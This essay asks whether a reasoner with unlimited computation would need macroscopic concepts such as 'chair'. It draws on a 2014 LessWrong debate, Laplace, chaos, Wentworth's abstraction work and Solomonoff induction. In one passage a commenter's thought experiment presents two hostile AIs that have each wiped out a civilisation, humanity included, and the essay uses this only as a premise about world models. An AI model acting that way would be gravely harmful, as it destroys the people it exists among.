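# Would a model of the world built from first principles need the concept of a chair?

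## The question and the exchange that posed it

In physics, a wooden chair is an arrangement of atoms, and the word "chair" does not appear in the laws that govern their motion. A reasoner who knew the arrangement and the laws, and could calculate without limit, could presumably predict how every atom would move, and therefore whether the chair would hold the next person to sit on it. Would such a reasoner have any use for the concept of a chair? One answer is that concepts like chair, wave and flower are conveniences for minds that cannot do the full calculation, and that a more powerful mind would drop them. Another is that anything worth calling a model of the world would contain these concepts, or something like them, however powerful the mind that built it. Most of the writing on the question comes from philosophy, information theory and online forums, and much of the disagreement is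 about what it means to "need" a concept.

A *world model* is whatever a reasoner uses to predict its observations, whether that is a list of facts, a program or a trained network. The *base level* of a model is the lowest level of description it uses. Here, the base level for a chair is atoms and the laws of their motion, although physics also describes lower levels. A *macroscopic concept* groups very many base-level states together. A five-kilogram wooden chair contains about 4 × 10²⁶ atoms. If one of them moves by a fraction of its own width, the base-level state changes, but it is still the same chair and just as good for sitting on. "Chair" covers all of those states, and the states of every other chair too, whatever its material or number of legs.

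### From the afterlife to chairs

The question took this form in the comments on *What do rationalists think about the afterlife?*, which Adam Zerner posted on 13 May 2014 on LessWrong, a forum about how to reason well. Zerner argued that people have data only on consciousness that can make itself known to others, so nobody can rule out a consciousness that outlives the body undetected. Zerner also argued that the odds are fifty-fifty where there are no data.

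Several commenters objected. One of them, called the critic here, cited brain injuries as evidence that consciousness is a physical process. The critic emphasized split-brain cases, in which disconnecting parts of the brain also seems to disconnect the corresponding parts of consciousness. The critic added that nobody can explain how any physical process produces experience, and that "there are souls" doesn't explain it either.

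Another commenter, referred to here as the reductionist, took this up and soon shifted the discussion to the word "emergent". People call consciousness emergent when they mean that it exists only at or above a certain level of organisation. The reductionist saw the word as an admission of ignorance, a shortcut for people who cannot follow the matter at a more basic level. On this view, a model-builder without computational limits would need no shortcuts and could describe a chair, or a wave in the sea, at the most basic level. The dispute began with the reductionist's resulting claim that there is only the base level and that everything else is a "computational hack" by those who build models.

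The critic agreed that "emergence" explains nothing but rejected the rest. The critic argued that describing things as tables, chairs, mountains and rivers is much shorter than describing them in quarks, and asked how anyone knows that quarks are the bottom level. The critic also thought the unlimited model-builder, a being that finishes any finite computation in almost no time, was too magical for a useful thought experiment. Such a being "would not be making models at all". The critic didn't explain this remark, but the thought seems to be that people build models to avoid longer calculations, and a being for whom every calculation is equally short would have no reason to do so. Finally, the critic asked what the thesis would mean in anyone's experience. If everything above the base level is a mere hack, then so is the "I" who proposes the thesis, and the critic could not see how a person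 who took that seriously would stay sane.

The reductionist replied with a narrower claim: chairs and waves exist in the sense that the words refer to something, but the words are labels, good enough for daily life, and what they refer to is not a basic unit of the world. To tell labels from basic units, the reductionist proposed asking whether two supremely powerful model-builders would independently come up with "chair". If there is reason to think they would not, the concept belongs to some model-builders and is not fundamental to the world they are modelling. The reductionist also defended the use of impossible beings by comparing them to the limiting cases that computer scientists habitually reason about, such as Turing machines. Nobody could build these, but the extreme case shows whether a property holds in general. The critic rejected the comparison because a Turing machine, the standard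 idealised computer, has unlimited memory but still has to take its steps one after another.

The critic answered that both model-builders would arrive at "chair" if they were looking at human civilisation, but not if they were looking at intelligent octopuses in the methane lakes of Titan, Saturn's largest moon. They would also arrive at less parochial concepts, such as integers, calculus, atoms, molecules and fluid dynamics. The critic then challenged the distinction between hacks and fundamentals. Physicists had the concept of an atom before they found that atoms have parts, and the concept of a proton before anyone thought of quarks. The critic asked whether atoms were fundamental until that discovery and a hack afterwards. If only a later theory can show which things are hacks, it is hard to say what someone discovers today in finding that a chair is one. Mathematics raises the same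 difficulty, because algebraic groups can be defined in set theory, but few people would conclude that they are merely a computational hack over sets.

### Whether layers bring error

The reductionist then turned from the unlimited model-builder to one that is merely very powerful, and argued that it needs fewer intermediate layers as its computing power grows, because it can compute macroscopic events from a few levels down, even if not from the very bottom. The reductionist added that dropping a layer would also make the model more accurate, since each layer can introduce errors.

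How a layer lets mistakes in is easiest to see with a little notation. Write *x* for the exact state of the chair and its surroundings, atom by atom, and *T* for the base-level law that turns this state into the state one second later, *T(x)*. A *coarse-graining* is a rule *f* that maps many detailed states to one less detailed state. For the chair, *f(x)* might take only the values "upright", "tipped over" and "broken". An *abstraction layer* is a set of such coarse-grained concepts together with rules of their own, which one can use without consulting the level below. "An upright chair stays upright if nobody disturbs it" is a rule of this kind. Call the rules of the layer *S*. There are then two ways to predict the chair. One can run the atoms forward and coarse-grain the result, which gives *f(T(x))*, or one can coarse-grain first and apply the chair rules, which gives *S(f(x))*. The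 layer is free of error exactly when

*S(f(x)) = f(T(x))* for every state *x*.

For real chairs, the equation nearly always holds. It can fail when a leg has a hairline crack, because *f(x)* is "upright" with or without the crack, but the crack can change *f(T(x))*. The reductionist gave a similar example, in which people put chairs down without thinking about atoms until one day an atomic "butterfly effect", invisible from the macroscopic layer, produces something nobody expected. The reductionist also allowed for the case in which nothing is lost in translation between levels, where the equation always holds.

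The critic expected more resources to lead to more layers of abstraction. This has happened in the history of programming, where more computing power has brought more layers because working that way is more efficient. The critic also argued that efficiency matters however much power is available, so a thought experiment that assumes efficiency doesn't matter is useless.

### The visitor from Alpha Centauri

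The reductionist's most elaborate argument is a story about two hostile AIs. One has wiped out humanity, and the other has wiped out the inhabitants of Alpha Centauri, who were floating, sentient bags of gas. The AIs meet over a game of cards and compare their models of reality. Both models are perfectly accurate, so presumably they are isomorphic, meaning that each matches the other part for part, and their shortest representations are identical. No program can find the shortest representation in general, so the reductionist allows both models to be somewhat longer than necessary. The gas bags never sat down, and the model from Alpha Centauri contains nothing that corresponds easily to a chair. The reductionist asks whether this makes its physics any less powerful or accurate.

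The reductionist thought that such a model would not need the concept of a chair. The second AI might add an entry for chairs to its databanks after hearing about humans, or both AIs might do without such concepts and describe every object in terms of its atoms. On this view, the entry would bring "no added accuracy, no added model fidelity, no added predictive power". Only an AI too weak to describe everything in terms of atoms would resort to words like "chair" and "flower".

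The critic conceded much of this at once, agreeing that the AI from Alpha Centauri has no use for the concept of a chair and is no worse off without it, and that it will have the concept once the other AI has told it something of human history. But this does not settle what an AI would do if it had human beings in front of it from the start, and the critic had two further arguments about that case.

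The first concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs together all possible programs and gives shorter ones more weight. If "chair" or "hydrogen" turned up in the workings of such a method, it would be a concept that a fundamental way of thinking produces, no matter who carries it out. The critic could not see why anyone would then still need to distinguish a hack from a thing that really exists.

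The second is about where knowledge comes from. Nobody can see a quark, and people can barely see even a few atoms. A reasoner forms ideas of macroscopic things from the signals that reach it. The critic therefore denied that ordinary perception approximates some real computation in terms of quarks that people could carry out if they were better at seeing and calculating. The discovery of lower levels has explained in general terms what happens at higher levels, but has been of little help in specific computations. The critic also briefly dismissed both the doctrine that chairs have an essence and the doctrine that nothing exists except fundamental particles.

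The reductionist wanted the distinction to guard against answers like "consciousness is emergent." In the reductionist's view, chairs are real only because atoms are real, atoms are real only because of whatever they consist of, and so on down. Someone who forgets this dependence may come to treat a macroscopic layer as self-contained, and then offer emergence as an explanation of consciousness. The reductionist did not object to people talking about consciousness or chairs at the level most accessible to them.

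### Five senses of "need"

Neither commenter explained what it means for a model to need a concept. "Need" can mean at least five things, and whether the model needs the concept of a chair may depend on which meaning is used.

A model needs the concept of a chair for *accuracy* if leaving it out makes some prediction worse, however large the model is and however long it runs. Suppose a model tracks all 4 × 10²⁶ atoms of the chair and has the physical laws right. If it already predicts that the cracked leg will give way, adding a separate entry for "chair" cannot make that prediction more accurate.

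A model built from first principles may need the concept of a chair for brevity, if every model that does equally well without it is longer. "Six chairs round a table" takes a few words, while a list of the atoms would take more paper than exists. But the short description leaves out where the atoms are, so a fair comparison has to fix beforehand what each description must allow a reader to work out.

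Another consideration is *learning from limited data*. Someone who has seen twenty chairs each hold a person will expect the next chair to hold too. But every one of these chairs is a new arrangement of atoms. Unless the reasoner already knows the atomic laws and has measured the atoms, the earlier chairs are evidence about the next one only if the reasoner groups them together in some way.

*Computing in time* is a separate problem, because a reasoner can have all the data and a correct theory and still get the answer too late. A person about to sit down has perhaps a second. No existing computer could simulate every atom of the chair in that time, or even in a year, but the person can immediately apply the rule that sound chairs hold people.

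Finally, a reasoner may need the concept for *acting or communicating*. Someone told to "bring another chair" has to work out which objects in the house would satisfy the speaker, and a prediction of where every atom will be tomorrow doesn't by itself answer that.

Many of the claims in the thread do not contradict one another once they are sorted this way. The reductionist's claim that the AI from Alpha Centauri loses nothing was about accuracy. The critic's reply that talk of chairs is far shorter than talk of quarks was about brevity, and a concept can shorten a model without improving any of its predictions. The critic's remarks about perception were about learning. The reductionist never had to answer them, because the story of the card game starts with two perfect models and doesn't explain how anyone acquired them. The critic also granted that the second AI would acquire the concept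 by being told about humans, and in that case the concept is needed for communication.

The reductionist and the critic came closest to disagreeing directly over the number of layers, where both were talking about what a reasoner does with more computing power. But the reductionist also argued that each layer adds error, which the critic's software example does not address. The example is also ambiguous, because layers of software save work for programmers but may or may not save any for the machine.

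Two of the reductionist's claims are not about need in any of the five senses. One is that only the base level is real, since a reasoner might be able to do without a concept that still stands for something in the world. The other is the test of independent discovery. Two model-builders might both arrive at "chair" because both are short of time, or because both must deal with people who ask for chairs. Their agreement would then show that they share a need, but not which one, or whether builders without that need would also agree.

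## What a reasoner with unlimited computation could do without

The unlimited model-builder of the 2014 exchange resembles what later writers called Laplace's demon. In *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795, Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and can carry out the necessary calculations. It could describe the motions of the largest bodies and the lightest atom in a single formula. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past.

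Laplace thought that the path of a molecule in air is as certain as the orbit of a planet, and that only human ignorance makes the two look different. His evidence came from astronomy. Edmond Halley had realised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its orbit, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun at about the beginning of April 1759, which was right to within a few weeks. Clairaut treated the comet, the sun and the planets as single bodies and did not track the comet's atoms, so Laplace's best example of the method relied on macroscopic concepts. Laplace thought that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he described.

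He was writing about probability and had no view on whether such an intelligence would think about chairs. To reach that conclusion, one has to add a premise about need:

1. Everything that happens follows from base-level laws.
2. The reasoner knows those laws and the exact state of the world at some moment.
3. The reasoner can compute any consequence of what it knows.
4. A model does not need a concept that adds nothing to the accuracy of its predictions.
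5. Therefore, the reasoner's model does not need the concept of a chair.

We can call a reasoner with this knowledge and computing power a *Laplacean reasoner*. If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. The reasoner has the exact state *x* and can compute *T(x)*, the state one second later. Telling it that the chair is upright now, which is the value of the coarse-graining *f(x)*, adds nothing, because it can work out *f(x)* from *x*.

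The reasoner needs *f* only to understand somebody's question about chairs, such as whether the chair will be upright. If nobody asks it about chairs, it can stop at *T(x)*, like the Martians imagined by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who predict people from physics alone.

The premise about need holds only if "need" means need for accuracy. Anyone who means need for brevity, learning, speed or communication can reject it. It is more interesting to grant the premise and see whether the rest of the argument is sound.

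Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. So a reasoner that computes as ordinary computers do can't work out every consequence of the laws of a world with computers in it, even with unlimited time and memory. But this limit concerns questions about an endless future. Predicting whether a chair will hold somebody for the next minute takes a finite calculation, at least if the laws are computable. The assumption that the reasoner knows the exact state of the world is a bigger problem than the assumption of unlimited computation.

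### How much there is to know

Wood consists mainly of cellulose and similar compounds. The repeating unit of cellulose has 21 atoms, and a mole of these units weighs 162 grams, so a mole of atoms in wood weighs about 7.7 grams. A five-kilogram wooden chair therefore contains about 650 moles of atoms, or about 4 × 10²⁶ atoms.

Suppose the reasoner stores 100 bits for each atom. That allows about 17 bits for each of six numbers, three for the atom's position relative to its neighbours and three for its velocity, which is enough to fix each number to about one part in 100,000 of its range. The whole chair would take 4 × 10²⁸ bits, enough to fill five million billion one-terabyte drives.

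Saying where the whole chair is and which way it faces also takes six numbers, three coordinates and three angles. At 50 bits each, that is 300 bits, enough to place the chair in a large room to much less than the width of an atom. John Wentworth, an independent researcher working on a mathematical account of abstraction, made the same comparison with a water bottle in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The bottle contains something like a mole of particles, but about six parameters summarise its position. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that one also needs to know whether the lid is open, and Wentworth agreed that this would add a few more parameters.

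The 300-bit summary omits the chair's shape and would be the same if one leg had a hairline crack, but it is shorter than the list of atoms by a factor of about 10²⁶. This difference doesn't matter to a Laplacean reasoner, which has unlimited storage. It does matter for understanding what sort of being the argument is about, because even the list's 4 × 10²⁸ bits fall far short of the *exact* state. The list records each number describing an atom to 17 binary digits, while an exact position has infinitely many if space is continuous.

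### What computing power cannot supply

Unlimited computation is different from unlimited information, though the two are easy to confuse. A toy world shows the difference. Its state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, such as 0.0110101.... Its only law is that every second the first digit after the point disappears and the others move one place to the left. After one second, the state is 0.110101..., and after two it is 0.10101....

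A reasoner that has measured the first 100 digits can predict the leading digit for 99 seconds. After 100 seconds, the leading digit is the one originally in place 101, which the reasoner never measured. The calculation is easy, and a faster computer could not supply the missing digit.

Colliding gas molecules behave similarly. If a reasoner's prediction of where one round molecule will strike another is wrong by a small distance *ε*, the predicted angle of the bounce will be wrong by roughly *ε/d*, where *d* is the width of a molecule. The molecule then travels a distance *λ*, the *mean free path*, before its next collision, and the angular error grows into a position error of roughly *ελ/d*. Each collision therefore multiplies the error by about *λ/d*.

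In air at sea level this factor is large. The Santa Fe Institute's *Molecular Collisions (How Far, How Fast, How Long)* puts the mean free path at about 10⁻⁷ metres, or hundreds of molecular diameters, and a glossary entry on oxygen, IUPAC's *mean free path, λ*, gives nearly the same distance. Take 200 as a round figure. After *n* collisions, an initial error *ε₀* has grown to

*εₙ = ε₀ × 200ⁿ*.

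Once the error is as large as a molecule, the reasoner no longer knows which molecule will be hit next, and the measurement has stopped helping. If the first measurement was good to *b* bits, so that *ε₀ = d/2ᵇ*, this happens when

*n = b / log₂ 200 ≈ b / 7.6*.

Every collision uses up nearly eight bits of the initial precision. With 100 bits for each coordinate, the reasoner can follow the molecules through 13 collisions. An air molecule collides about five billion times a second, so 13 collisions take less than three billionths of a second. Doubling the number of bits only doubles that time. To predict one second ahead, the reasoner would need almost 40 billion bits for each coordinate of each molecule. Physicists doubt that distance keeps its ordinary meaning at the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Measuring a position that precisely would give about 84 bits, enough for 11 collisions.

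The figure of 200 is rough. In *Largest Lyapunov Exponent for Many Particle Systems at Low Densities*, van Zon, van Beijeren and Dellago derive a factor of several hundred for a gas as thin as air. They also found that errors grow faster than the simple calculation suggests, because a molecule the reasoner has tracked well takes on the larger error of the molecule it hits. In a very large gas, this makes the exponent grow about 4.3 times as fast. None of this changes the conclusion much, since the time depends only on the logarithm of the factor. A collision that multiplied the error by 4,000 would use up 12 bits instead of eight.

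Perfect knowledge of the room alone would not be enough to predict how its molecules move. In 1914 the mathematician Émile Borel argued that moving a tiny mass at an astronomical distance is enough to upset predictions about the molecules of a gas on Earth. If one gram of matter four light years away moves by one centimetre, the change in its gravity, once it arrives, shifts two colliding air molecules relative to each other by perhaps 10⁻¹⁰⁸ metres in the time between collisions. If each collision multiplies that shift by 200, it reaches the size of a molecule after about 43 collisions, or roughly ten billionths of a second.

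A reasoner that has unlimited computation but has to measure things is far from a Laplacean reasoner, which also knows the exact state of the world. The argument from first principles needs both the computation and that knowledge, but people discussing very powerful minds on forums tend to argue only for the computation.

### What the collisions leave alone

Some measurements of a gas stay accurate however many times its molecules collide. When two molecules collide elastically, one may speed up and the other slow down, but their total energy stays the same. If the reasoner measures the total energy of a gas in a sealed, perfectly insulated container to within 1 per cent, the figure is still accurate to within 1 per cent after a trillion collisions. The number of molecules and the volume of the container don't change either. For a simple gas, these three quantities determine the temperature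 and the pressure.

Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, used this contrast in a review of Wentworth's work to separate a superintelligence from an omniscient being. Number the particles of an ideal gas that obeys classical mechanics, and try to predict the velocity of particle 57 after a long time. With precise enough knowledge of the starting state, and enough computing power to simulate everything that follows, one can get the right answer. Everyone else has to fall back on the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a velocity *v* is proportional to

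*exp(−mv² / 2kT)*,

where *m* is the mass of the particle, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. For particles without internal motion, *kT* is two thirds of the average energy per particle. The only thing about the starting state that still appears in the prediction is the energy.

Soares argued that energy, "or something equivalent", is therefore an abstraction that even a superintelligence must use. A mind slightly cleverer than a physicist does not discover a quantity that better predicts particle 57. Predictions improve as a reasoner learns physics, then stop improving until it can simulate the system perfectly. Only an omniscient being could do without energy. He expected that one could prove theorems to this effect for an ideal gas, but had not seen any written from quite this point of view.

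This seems right about the information, but it's less clear what it shows about concepts. A reasoner with unlimited computation and limited measurements might never have heard of energy. It could still list every exact state compatible with its measurements, give each a probability, run them all forward and count how often particle 57 ends up at each velocity. If the list is reasonable and the gas mixes well, the result will be very close to the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution. The reasoner needs whatever its measurements revealed about the energy, and its prediction depends on very little else, but it never had to define energy or keep a separate record of it. The phrase "in some form" allows for this. Someone who wants to show that the reasoner has the *concept* of energy has to say more about what having a concept involves.

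The gas is one example of a more general account that Wentworth gives. On this account, a chunk of the world contains an enormous amount of information, but noise wipes out nearly all of it before it can affect anything far away in space or, as with the gas, far in the future. An abstraction is a summary of the information that survives. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth gave the example of a gear in a gearbox, whose rotation speed is information shared across the whole gear. He also described what he calls the telephone theorem, which applies to worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours. According to the theorem, information stays relevant at very great distances only if each step along the way passes it on almost perfectly.

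The classical laws of motion are reversible, so anyone who knew the exact later state could run it backwards and recover the starting state. The information is therefore preserved, but it becomes spread over combinations of details. If somebody tosses two coins out of sight and reveals only that they match, the listener knows something about the pair and nothing about either coin. Similarly, what a reasoner knew about the positions of the molecules turns into knowledge of relations among the fine details of all of them, which doesn't help the reasoner work out where any one molecule is. Knowledge of the energy does not get spread out in this way.

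But even if most systems behave like this, the summary may not be short. Summarizing a mole of numbers might remove only ten million of them. People found by observation that a gas takes three numbers to summarize and a water bottle about six, and Wentworth treats the size of the summary as an empirical question.

### Laws that give only probabilities

The discussion so far has assumed classical physics. In quantum mechanics, the premise that everything follows from base-level laws has to be read differently, because on the most familiar interpretations even a complete description of the present gives only probabilities for what someone will observe next.

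This can matter for objects much larger than atoms. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated how many collisions it takes for quantum uncertainty about positions to grow until it is unclear which object will be hit next. It takes eight collisions for billiard balls, which start with an uncertainty of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, and 25 for bumper cars. The formula breaks down for air, because the uncertainty is already about 18 times the radius of a molecule before the first collision. The calculation of 13 collisions from 100 bits was therefore generous, since nobody could have had the 100 bits in real air.

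Albrecht and Phillips also make a much bolder claim, that every successful practical use of probability goes back to quantum uncertainty. They trace the uncertainty of a coin toss to the nerves that control the hand. The timing of a nerve signal varies by about a millisecond, which is enough to change the coin's flight by half a turn, and they argue that this variation comes from the jostling of molecules in water. They offer this as a plausibility argument and admit that they have probably left out significant factors. The collision figures do not depend on this argument.

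Some interpretations of quantum mechanics, such as many-worlds, are deterministic. In many-worlds, the laws fix the future of the whole quantum state, and every possible outcome happens in some branch of it. A being that knew this state would still not know which outcome a given observer will see. Soares remarked that for this reason not even gods could know "the" initial conditions, because there is no single set of them.

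This means we can't be certain that the reasoner could do without the concept of a chair, but I doubt it is a reason to think the reasoner needs one.

The reasoner can compute the probability of every base-level outcome and add up the probabilities of those in which the chair stays standing. Using the concept of a chair would not improve the result. The Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution of energy is harder to do without, because the perfect simulation that would let an omniscient being dispense with it is impossible if exact classical positions do not exist. Albrecht and Phillips expect that physicists could in principle derive that kind of distribution from the quantum state, so a being that knew the state would arrive at the same statistics as everyone else.

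### A reasoner inside the world

Laplace's intelligence seems to look at the world from outside, but a reasoner that is part of the world has to store its knowledge in some of the world's matter. At one bit per atom, the 4 × 10²⁸ bits for the chair would need as many atoms as 100 such chairs contain, or half a tonne of wood. The reasoner's memory could not hold a record of the whole world, because that record would have to include the memory itself.

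In the AXRP interview, Filan asked Wentworth why anyone inside a deterministic world should be uncertain, since events can go only one way. Wentworth answered that the atoms of one person cannot encode both their own state and the state of everything else, unless the rest of the universe has some extremely simple structure. Filan then asked whether it does, since thermodynamics is often taken to imply that the universe began in a low-entropy state, which might be easy to describe. They did not pursue the point, but a reasoner with unlimited computation and a short description of the beginning might be able to calculate the present instead of storing it, although it would still have to find its own place in the result.

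Another limit remains however much memory the reasoner has. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, concluded that Laplace was wrong, "in a limited sense", even about a classical universe without chaos. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, adds that the limits hold in a finite universe and for devices that can compute more than any Turing machine.

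In the proof, *u* is a complete history of the universe, *X(u)* is the question that a device considers in that history, and *Y(u)* is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device can *infer* a feature of the world, *Γ(u)*, if for each possible value *γ* there is a question that it answers with yes exactly when *Γ(u) = γ*, in every history in which it considers that question. The device cannot infer the opposite of its own answer, *Γ(u) = −Y(u)*, because it would need a question that it answers with yes exactly when this feature is 1, which is when it answers no.

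Wolpert also shows that no universe can contain more than one device of an especially powerful kind, his counterpart to the universal Turing machine. That is a problem for a story in which two AIs with perfect models of reality play cards with each other.

But the question that defeats the device is about the device itself. The proof leaves open the possibility that the device correctly predicts every atom of a chair in a corner, provided nobody consults the device about it. The device cannot correctly predict whether someone will sit in the chair if that person waits for the prediction and then does the opposite. So a reasoner inside the world cannot be omniscient, but this gives it no particular reason to think in terms of chairs.

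### From energy to chairs

A reasoner that doesn't know the exact state of the world has the most reason to keep energy in its model, because an exact law conserves it. Temperature comes next, since it follows from the energy once a gas has reached equilibrium. No comparable law conserves chairs, since burning one destroys it but leaves all the energy and atoms.

A chair does last for an afternoon, however, because its atoms vibrate unpredictably around positions that stay put. At room temperature, breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes about 140 times the typical thermal energy *kT*, so thermal motion almost never breaks one. A reasoner with imperfect measurements would therefore learn a lot about the room this evening from the chair's shape, position and orientation, and almost nothing from the velocities its atoms had at noon.

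That is a real gain for macroscopic description, but it only supports "a rigid body of this shape, here". The concept of a chair also includes beanbags, and it excludes a tree stump of the right height that nobody has thought of sitting on. Those boundaries depend on people and what they do with things. Soares had what he called a wild hope that concepts like "tree" and "window" might turn out to resemble energy. But he guessed that a standard loose enough to include windows would also include a great many other abstractions, and that which of them a mind uses depends on its design, training and goals.

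Wentworth accepts that chaos in physical systems does not account for all human concepts. One reader gave the example of calling a document about an ancient event "accurate" when hardly any other trace of the event remains. The document's accuracy may no longer make a predictable difference to anything, but people still understand what it means for it to be accurate or inaccurate. Wentworth thinks his broader account, on which an abstraction summarises whatever is relevant far away, can cover such cases if the things to be summarised include people's models of the world. He also said in the interview that his current mathematics does not handle mathematical abstractions such as groups.

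Limited information may give the reasoner a less direct reason to use the concept of a chair. A reasoner that looks at a chair sees only its surface. The laws of physics allow both a hollow painted shell and solid oak, and the two can look the same. To predict whether the chair will hold someone's weight, the reasoner has to judge which is more likely, and the base-level laws alone will not settle that, however fast it computes. It could rely on what it has found inside similar objects, in which case it has begun to group them. Or it could calculate, starting from the beginning of the universe, how often trees, carpenters and customers arise and which objects end up in rooms as a result.

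## Where a chair could appear in Solomonoff induction

A reasoner that can't tell a solid chair from a hollow shell by looking needs a rule for deciding which is more likely. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 and the critic brought into the 2014 thread, is one such rule. It starts with no knowledge of atoms or furniture, so we can ask whether either would appear in a model built from observations alone.

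The observations arrive as a stream of bits. Call the bits so far *x*, and take a *universal* computer, meaning one that can run any program. Consider every possible program, and keep those whose output begins with *x*. Whatever a program prints after *x* is its prediction. A program that is *l* bits long gets the weight 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves its weight. The total weight is

*M(x) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾*,

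where the sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, leaving out those that merely add useless bits to the end of another. The probability that the next bit is 1 is *M(x1) / M(x)*, where *x1* is *x* followed by a 1.

Suppose only two of the remaining programs are short enough to matter. One has 10 bits and prints 1 next, and the other has 12 bits and prints 0. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probability that the next bit is 1 is 80 per cent. If the next bit is 0, the shorter program is permanently ruled out.

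*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) derives the weights' apparent bias towards simplicity from treating all programs of the same length equally. A 10-bit program can be padded with meaningless bits to a length of 100 in 2⁹⁰ ways, and a 12-bit program in only 2⁸⁸ ways, so the shorter one turns up four times as often among all 100-bit programs. The treatise also shows that the sum amounts to a mixture of all computable models that give probabilities, along with some that a computer can only approximate. The mixture can therefore handle a world with chance in it.

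How well does it predict? Suppose a process *μ* produces the stream, and some program can compute its probabilities. Write *K(μ)* for its description length, the number of bits in the shortest such program. At each step, take the difference between the true probability of a 1 and the probability that the mixture gives it, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over the whole endless stream, is at most

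*(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)*, or about *0.35 × K(μ)*,

plus a constant that does not depend on how much data there is. (Rathmanner and Hutter give twice this figure because they add up the errors for both values of the next bit.) If the process takes 10,000 bits to describe, the total is about 3,500. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the mixture should make at most about 350,000 errors of that size or larger, however long the stream. The bound doesn't say when they will occur.

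In the formula, a program's weight does not depend on its running time. A program that needs a trillion years to print the next bit has the same weight as an equally long one that needs a microsecond. Other measures, such as the one in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), account for computing limits and can favour different models.

The stream also has to be raw. Machinelearning's *Abstracting sensory data in Solomonoff induction*, a short wiki entry, gives the example of someone predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The input should be everything the person has ever observed, including how bright the sun was each day and what breakfast looked like, rather than a row of 1s standing for past sunrises. Likewise, we can't supply the sentence "there are six chairs" as input, so any chairs in the model have to appear in the programs.

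In one sense chairs certainly appear, because the mixture contains every program. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an encyclopedia entry, points out that the mixture includes an exact copy of the reader, trying to predict the next bit. That copy thinks about chairs, but it takes so many bits to describe that its weight is close to zero. So the useful question is whether programs with a concept of chairs ever hold much of the weight.

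### A camera in a room

In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) replaces the human observer with a video camera to avoid modeling a person. The camera's file is the only evidence, and he calls everything a theory adds to it "pure 'imagination'".

Imagine such a camera on the wall of a room where people come in, move the chairs and leave. It records 25 frames a second, and each frame is one observation. One program in the mixture tracks objects. It has a list of rigid shapes and their positions, and rules such as "a chair stays where it is until someone moves it" and "nearer things hide farther things".

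Another program runs physics from the start of the universe and then locates the camera. If the laws involve chance, it works through every possible history, discards those that conflict with the frames so far, and adds up the probabilities of the remaining histories for each possible next frame. No computer could do this, but the formula doesn't limit how much computation a program can use.

Hutter estimates that a program for known physics would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and guesses that the shortest version might be a tenth as long. He calls these figures rules of thumb. At the lower figure, the physics program is 16,000 bits long. If the object program is 6,000 bits long, it starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the physics program.

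Each frame changes this ratio. If a model gave a frame the probability *P* before it arrived, the model's *loss* on that frame is log₂(1/*P*) bits. A model that always loses one bit more than another sees its relative weight halve with every frame. Suppose the object program loses only 0.01 bit more per frame than the physics program, on average. Its relative weight then falls by about 0.7 per cent per frame, and it stays ahead for

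10,000 / 0.01 = 1,000,000 frames,

or about 11 hours. The change of leader is quick when it comes. A thousand frames before that point, the object program still has about 1,000 times the weight of the physics program, and a thousand frames after it the ratio is reversed. The whole change takes 80 seconds.

On these figures, the concept of a chair is *explicit* at first but not later. A concept is explicit if the model has a distinct component standing for it. It is a separate question whether the physics program still has the concept implicitly, because one could work it out from the rest of the program.

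### Whether chairs would come first

The figures assume that the object program is much shorter than physics and predicts almost as well. Neither is obvious.

Some programs are much simpler than both. One predicts that the next frame will match the last, with a little noise. It does well while nobody is in the room and badly when somebody moves a chair. If it is 1,000 bits long and loses an average of one bit more per frame than physics, the programs rank as follows.

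| Program | Length in bits | Extra loss per frame | Has the most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last frame | 1,000 | 1 bit | for the first three and a half minutes |
| Track objects | 6,000 | 0.01 bit | from then until about 11 hours |
| Run physics | 16,000 | none | after that |

Here a program with a component for chairs is the second to lead, but with different figures it might never lead. Suppose a decent object program takes 15,500 bits and loses half a bit per frame. It would need 29,000 frames to overtake the program that repeats the last frame, but the physics program would overtake the object program after 1,000. The program that repeats the last frame would lead for ten minutes and the physics program from then on, so no program with a component for chairs would ever lead.

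I think the second set of figures is closer to the truth. A wireframe chair with 100 corners takes 3,000 bits if each of its 300 coordinates takes 10 bits. The object program also needs rules for light, shadows, doors and the way people walk. In physics, all of these follow from the same few pages of laws, but the object program has to include a rule for each, so a really good one might well be longer than physics.

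The figure of 0.01 bit for the loss may also be too low. The physics program can better predict how people behave, because it computes every history in which people evolve and then furnish a room. If that saves it one bit per frame, the object program's 10,000-bit head start lasts less than seven minutes. But an object program can be improved a little at a time. A rule that people usually sit in the chair by the window might add 200 bits to the program and save that many within a few days. A series of ever longer object programs could therefore hold the lead for some time.

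The order in which concepts appear depends on program lengths and prediction losses that nobody has measured. But the formula does imply that a program whose loss is higher than another's by a fixed amount per frame will eventually have less weight, however short it is.

### Finding the camera

Even a perfect theory of the universe can't predict the camera's file without a description of where the camera is. Hutter's extreme example is a tiny program that prints the binary numbers in order (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). It will eventually print every possible recording, including this one, but specifying where this recording starts in the output takes about as many bits as the recording itself. Hutter therefore counts the location as part of a theory's length.

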